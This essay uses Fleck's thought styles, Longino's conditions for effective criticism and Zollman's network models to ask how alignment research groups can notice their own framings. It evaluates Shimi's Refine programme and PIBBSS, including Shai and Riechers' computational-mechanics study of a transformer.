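Fleck thought that ideas change as people pass them on. Wang notes in *Dismantling the deficit model of science communication* that, in Fleck's account, the changes tend to be larger when people's thought styles differ more. Fleck thought an idea taken up by another collective could change slightly, acquire a new meaning or stop making sense altogether, and he saw this as an important source of new ideas. When someone misunderstands a specialist's term, the specialist may also have to explain the assumptions behind it, which can bring an old one to light.

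People who know two fields from the inside should be best placed to notice a framing, but they are rare. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fleck thought that few people join an esoteric circle and that they seldom join more than one. He also doubted that knowing two fields always helps. A physician can study both bacteria and the history of civilisation without conflict, but someone who works in two close fields has to reconcile them, and either produces little or creates a new style on the border. Hahn and Strassmann were in this position when they called themselves nuclear chemists. Their chemical results showed barium, but they hesitated because they also knew some physics.

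Contact often fails because people don't take outsiders seriously. In Fleck's view, we treat members of our own collective as normal and everyone else as more or less abnormal, so an outsider's objection sounds like ignorance. Wang cites Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England, after radioactive rain from Chernobyl fell on their hills in 1986. The government restricted sheep sales and at first expected to lift the ban after three weeks, but restrictions on the last farms didn't end until 2012. Government scientists had assumed that the soil would bind the radioactive caesium, as clay soils do, but the hills are largely acid peat, in which caesium stays available to plants.

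The farmers had no special knowledge of caesium, but they knew how much the land varied from place to place and how their sheep behaved, and they felt that the scientists ignored both. When the scientists penned sheep on test plots, the farmers warned that animals used to open hillsides would not thrive in pens. The scientists later abandoned the experiment for much the same reason. The inherited assumption was exposed mainly by caesium readings that stayed high, though the farmers could have helped expose it.

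Groups can also cooperate without learning much about each other's assumptions. The historian Peter Galison found that physicists and engineers who built particle detectors together worked out a simplified shared language that was enough to exchange what each side needed. Fleck thought that partial understanding of this kind left things out. If so, researchers may be most likely to notice a framing when contact between groups goes badly at first and both sides persist anyway.

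### What makes criticism effective

The American philosopher Helen Longino thinks science is objective to the extent that communities criticise their own assumptions effectively. One example in her *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) is the interpretation of chipped stones from early human sites. Anthropologists who thought men's hunting had driven human evolution saw the stones as hunting tools. In the 1970s others, many of them women, argued that women's gathering had been more important and saw the same stones as tools for digging up and preparing plants. Longino thought the stones could not be used to decide which account was right. But once there were two accounts, people could see that each depended on an assumption about whose behaviour mattered.

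She set four conditions for criticism to work, and a small group with one senior figure may have trouble with each of them.

- People need recognised places to criticise, such as journals and meetings. A small group can easily hold a weekly meeting, but if the mentor sets the agenda, it may discuss only how to carry out the plan.
- The community has to respond, so that its beliefs change over time. In 1934 the chemist Ida Noddack suggested in a journal that bombarded uranium might be breaking into several large pieces. Physicists and chemists ignored her for more than four years. She had a place to publish but got no response.
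- Critics and the people they criticise need some shared standards. A student who learned what counts as a good result from the mentor can find mistakes in a proof, but has no independent standard for judging whether the theorem was worth proving.
- People need roughly equal intellectual authority, so that a view wins because of the arguments for it and not because of its supporters' power. A mentor who writes references and helps to decide who gets funding has power over students even if they argue as equals.

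In *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), Longino called the last condition "tempered" equality, which allows for differences in knowledge. Without that allowance the condition would seem too strong, since a newcomer's objections are often mistaken and experts don't have time to answer them all. Tempered equality still requires people to judge an objection on its content, because a mentor cannot know that an objection is naive until somebody has thought about it.

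A group can meet all four conditions and still miss an assumption that every member shares. Longino recognized this and concluded that a community needs people with different points of view. Asking a member to play devil's advocate may not be enough. In an experiment published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that groups came up with more and better solutions when one member really disagreed than when one had been told to disagree. A critic who shares the group's framing can't question an assumption they haven't noticed. Mentors and students often choose each other because they agree, so a small group will usually have to look outside for people who really disagree.

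Longino meant her conditions for whole communities, so a small group does not have to meet them alone. The public comments on alignment theorists' posts give outsiders a place to object. The second condition is harder to check, because you would have to follow a group's main claims over several years to see whether any changed after criticism, not only whether the group replied.

### The case for keeping groups apart

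The philosopher Kevin Zollman has argued that a research community can have too much contact among its members, because a misleading result may then lead everyone to abandon a good idea at once.

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Zollman used a model that works as follows:

1. Several researchers each choose between two methods. They know that method A works half the time. Method B is new and may be slightly better or slightly worse.
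2. Each researcher starts with a different degree of confidence that B is better, and uses whichever method looks better.
3. In every round, each researcher tries the chosen method several times and shares the results with the people he or she is connected to.
4. Everyone updates their confidence by the rules of probability, and the next round begins.

People learn nothing about B by using A. If B is worse, the people using it will keep collecting results until they find out. But if B is better and everyone gives it up after a run of bad luck, nobody will collect the results that could correct the mistake.

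Suppose six researchers know that B works either 60 percent or 40 percent of the time, and the truth is 60 percent. Only Ana, who is 60 percent confident in B, and Ben, who is 70 percent confident, start by using it. Each success multiplies the odds that B is better by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. In the first round, Ana gets 3 successes in 10 and Ben gets 5. Ben's equal numbers of successes and failures leave his confidence unchanged, but Ana's four extra failures divide her odds by 1.5⁴, or about 5. The next round depends on whether Ben learns of Ana's result.

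| | Everyone hears every result | The six sit in a ring, with Ana and Ben on opposite sides |
|---|---|---|
| Ben's confidence at the start | 70 percent | 70 percent |
| Ben's confidence after the first round | 32 percent | 70 percent |
| Second round | Nobody tries B | Ben tries B and gets 7 successes in 10 |
| Ben's confidence after the second round | 32 percent, permanently | 92 percent |

In the ring, people hear only from their two neighbours. Ben's neighbours did not hear about Ana's bad luck, so his good result can convince them. A neighbour who was 40 percent confident in B becomes 77 percent confident and starts using it, and the news spreads from there. In Zollman's simulations, fully connected groups agreed sooner, because each member saw more results per round, but they more often agreed on the worse method.

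Zollman's 2010 paper *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* gives a possible example from medicine. Some doctors had long suspected that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. In 1954 Eddy Palmer examined samples from more than 1,000 stomachs and reported no sign that bacteria lived there. Most researchers then dropped the idea. The bacteria were there, but his stain did not show them well. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall took the idea up again around 1980 and eventually won a Nobel Prize for it. If fewer people had heard of Palmer's study, someone might have kept looking.

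Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor responded in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) by running the model with many more settings. They found that isolation helps only when the problem is hard, meaning that the methods are nearly equal, there are few researchers, and they collect little data at a time. In the example above, where B really works 60 percent of the time, 10 trials will produce 3 or fewer successes about 5 percent of the time. With 1,000 trials, B would practically never succeed less than half the time, so researchers might as well share everything and finish sooner. But if B works only 50.1 percent of the time, it will still look worse than A after 1,000 trials about 46 percent of the time.

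Alignment theory seems to belong at the hard end, because it has few researchers and they get little evidence about which approach is better. That is a reason to let the groups around Wentworth, Kosoy and ARC work separately for a while. But isolation helps in the model only because somebody keeps getting informative results that eventually reach the others. If a group's work produces almost no evidence about whether its approach is right, isolating it mostly preserves whatever the group already believes.

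The model also leaves out framings. All the researchers in it know both methods and agree on what counts as success. They never have to think of a third method or ask whether they are measuring the right thing. Fleck's case for exchange is about how people come to have ideas that none of them started with, so he and Zollman disagree less than it seems. A theorist could avoid adopting another group's view of which approach is promising and still ask its members what they think the problem is.

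An experiment by Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd, published in 2016, suggests that some separation followed by some contact helps groups combine different lines of work. Small groups played a computer game in which the best inventions required combining two separate lines of development. In groups where everyone could see everyone else's work, players tended to copy the same early success and follow one line. Partially connected groups kept both lines going and were more likely to combine them. The result depends on a game designed to have two lines worth combining, which real researchers cannot count on.

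### Refine's attempt to produce new approaches

In 2022 Adam Shimi set up Refine, a programme hosted by his employer, the AI company Conjecture, to try to produce alignment researchers whose approaches did not come from existing mentors. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) gives his reasoning, which is close to Fleck's and Kuhn's. He argued that nearly every way into the field relied on mentorship by established researchers. Newcomers learned a lot from these mentors but also absorbed their "ontological commitments", or assumptions about what the problem consists of. Those assumptions made it hard to explore a very different approach later. He described MATS as an accelerated PhD for existing agendas.

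Refine paid five people to take part from August to October 2022. They spent the first two weeks studying the history and philosophy of science and how to think about alignment as a research problem. For the next ten weeks they came up with ideas, discussed them with Shimi and wrote them up. Each discussion covered an idea's assumptions, what was interesting about it and where it failed. The participants then either developed the idea or wrote a short account of it and started on another. Shimi acted as a generalist mentor who could see merits and problems in almost any approach, in the hope of passing on fewer assumptions than a specialist would.

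The design had some weaknesses. A generalist has a framing too, and the participants had only one mentor, who taught them his own ideas about how science progresses. The participants also read posts by established theorists, including Wentworth and Christiano, before the programme. Wentworth, Kosoy and three others agreed to judge at least some of the results. People who have spent years on existing approaches may recognise a good new one, but they may also mistake it for a confused version of something they know.

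Shimi wanted "radically different agendas" and rated the programme 0 out of 5 by that standard. According to Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), two participants were pursuing their own research, though it was not radically different from established approaches. One was still working out an approach, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly.

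He blamed the result partly on recruitment. He had advertised on websites and chat groups used by effective altruists and rationalists, the communities from which most alignment researchers already came, so he was never going to recruit a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought he should have put more weight on choosing people who wanted to start conceptual research at once, could cope with the strain of working independently, had ideas of their own and could learn from mistakes. Most participants did well on these points, but each fell short on at least one. He thought the programme should also have begun with a brief overview of existing research and exercises in finding flaws in people's accounts of the problem.

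This last change might have worked against his aim. A tour of existing research could show newcomers which assumptions everyone shares, or it could teach them those assumptions. The Grand Masters who didn't fixate on the smothered mate knew more patterns than the players who did, which supports giving newcomers the tour. But the Grand Masters knew those patterns thoroughly, and nobody can learn several research approaches that well in a few weeks.

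The participants did report benefits, including publishing about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, meeting many researchers and becoming more productive. All five said they would highly recommend the programme and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. Several alignment researchers told Shimi that participants had a deep understanding of the alignment problem by the end, though he also received negative feedback. This praise is a little awkward for a programme meant to avoid passing on a framing, because researchers are likely to see deep understanding in people who largely share their view of the problem.

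Shimi did not plan a second round. He thought a proper attempt would take much more work, that MATS was already training conceptual researchers well, and that his own research mattered more. He had also come to doubt the aim of creating new researchers in the hope that they would find new directions, which seemed to him a way of leaving the hardest questions to somebody else.

A score of 0 out of 5 is very weak evidence about whether the idea can work. Suppose that 1 newcomer in 100 would develop a radically different agenda without help, and that Refine raised this to 1 in 10. Refine would then be a remarkable programme, but there would still be a 59 percent chance (0.9⁵) that none of five participants succeeded. Even a programme that worked for 45 percent of participants would score zero about once in 20 attempts. Shimi also had no comparison group, so nobody knows what these five people,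 or five similar applicants, would have done otherwise. The benefits are uncertain for the same reason, since participants could only guess what they had missed.

He also judged the results within weeks of the programme's end, which is early for a research agenda. In 2023 one participant, Tamsin Leake, founded an organisation called Orthogonal to work on an unusual mathematical proposal for what goal to give a powerful AI system. Someone scoring Refine a year later might have given it 1 out of 5, depending on what they counted as radically different and how much of the proposal they credited to the programme.

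### Recruiting people with a different training

PIBBSS (originally "Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems", now Principles of Intelligence) instead brings in researchers from fields that study such systems, including biology, physics and the social sciences. They arrive with a framing from their own discipline, so the programme does not have to keep them from acquiring one. Shimi noted that it aimed for variety in general and did not set out to create new approaches. According to Conjecture, it recruited a more diverse group than other programmes but had trouble with the fields furthest from alignment, such as the social sciences.

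One of the best-known results to come out of PIBBSS is from 2024, when Adam Shai, a neuroscientist then affiliated with it, and Paul Riechers, a physicist, applied computational mechanics to a neural network. Computational mechanics is a branch of physics that studies how much of the past a system has to track to predict the future. With colleagues, they trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences from a process with three hidden states. The best possible predictor would continually update the probability of each state. These three probabilities add up to 1, so they can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and for this process the points form an intricate fractal. Shai and colleagues worked out the fractal beforehand and then found it in the network's internal activity.

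Many researchers who study the inside of neural networks begin by asking which concepts a network represents. Shai and Riechers instead began by asking what any good predictor would have to keep track of, which gave them an exact prediction about the network that could have turned out to be wrong. One of their co-authors, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, had taken part in Refine.

This is a single success, and it is well known because it succeeded. To judge PIBBSS, we would need to count how many of its researchers changed how others see a problem, and compare them with people from the same disciplines who moved into alignment without it. Shai and Riechers had also learned elsewhere to ask their question, so their work is better evidence for recruiting people with different training than for the idea that a short programme can free people from their existing training.
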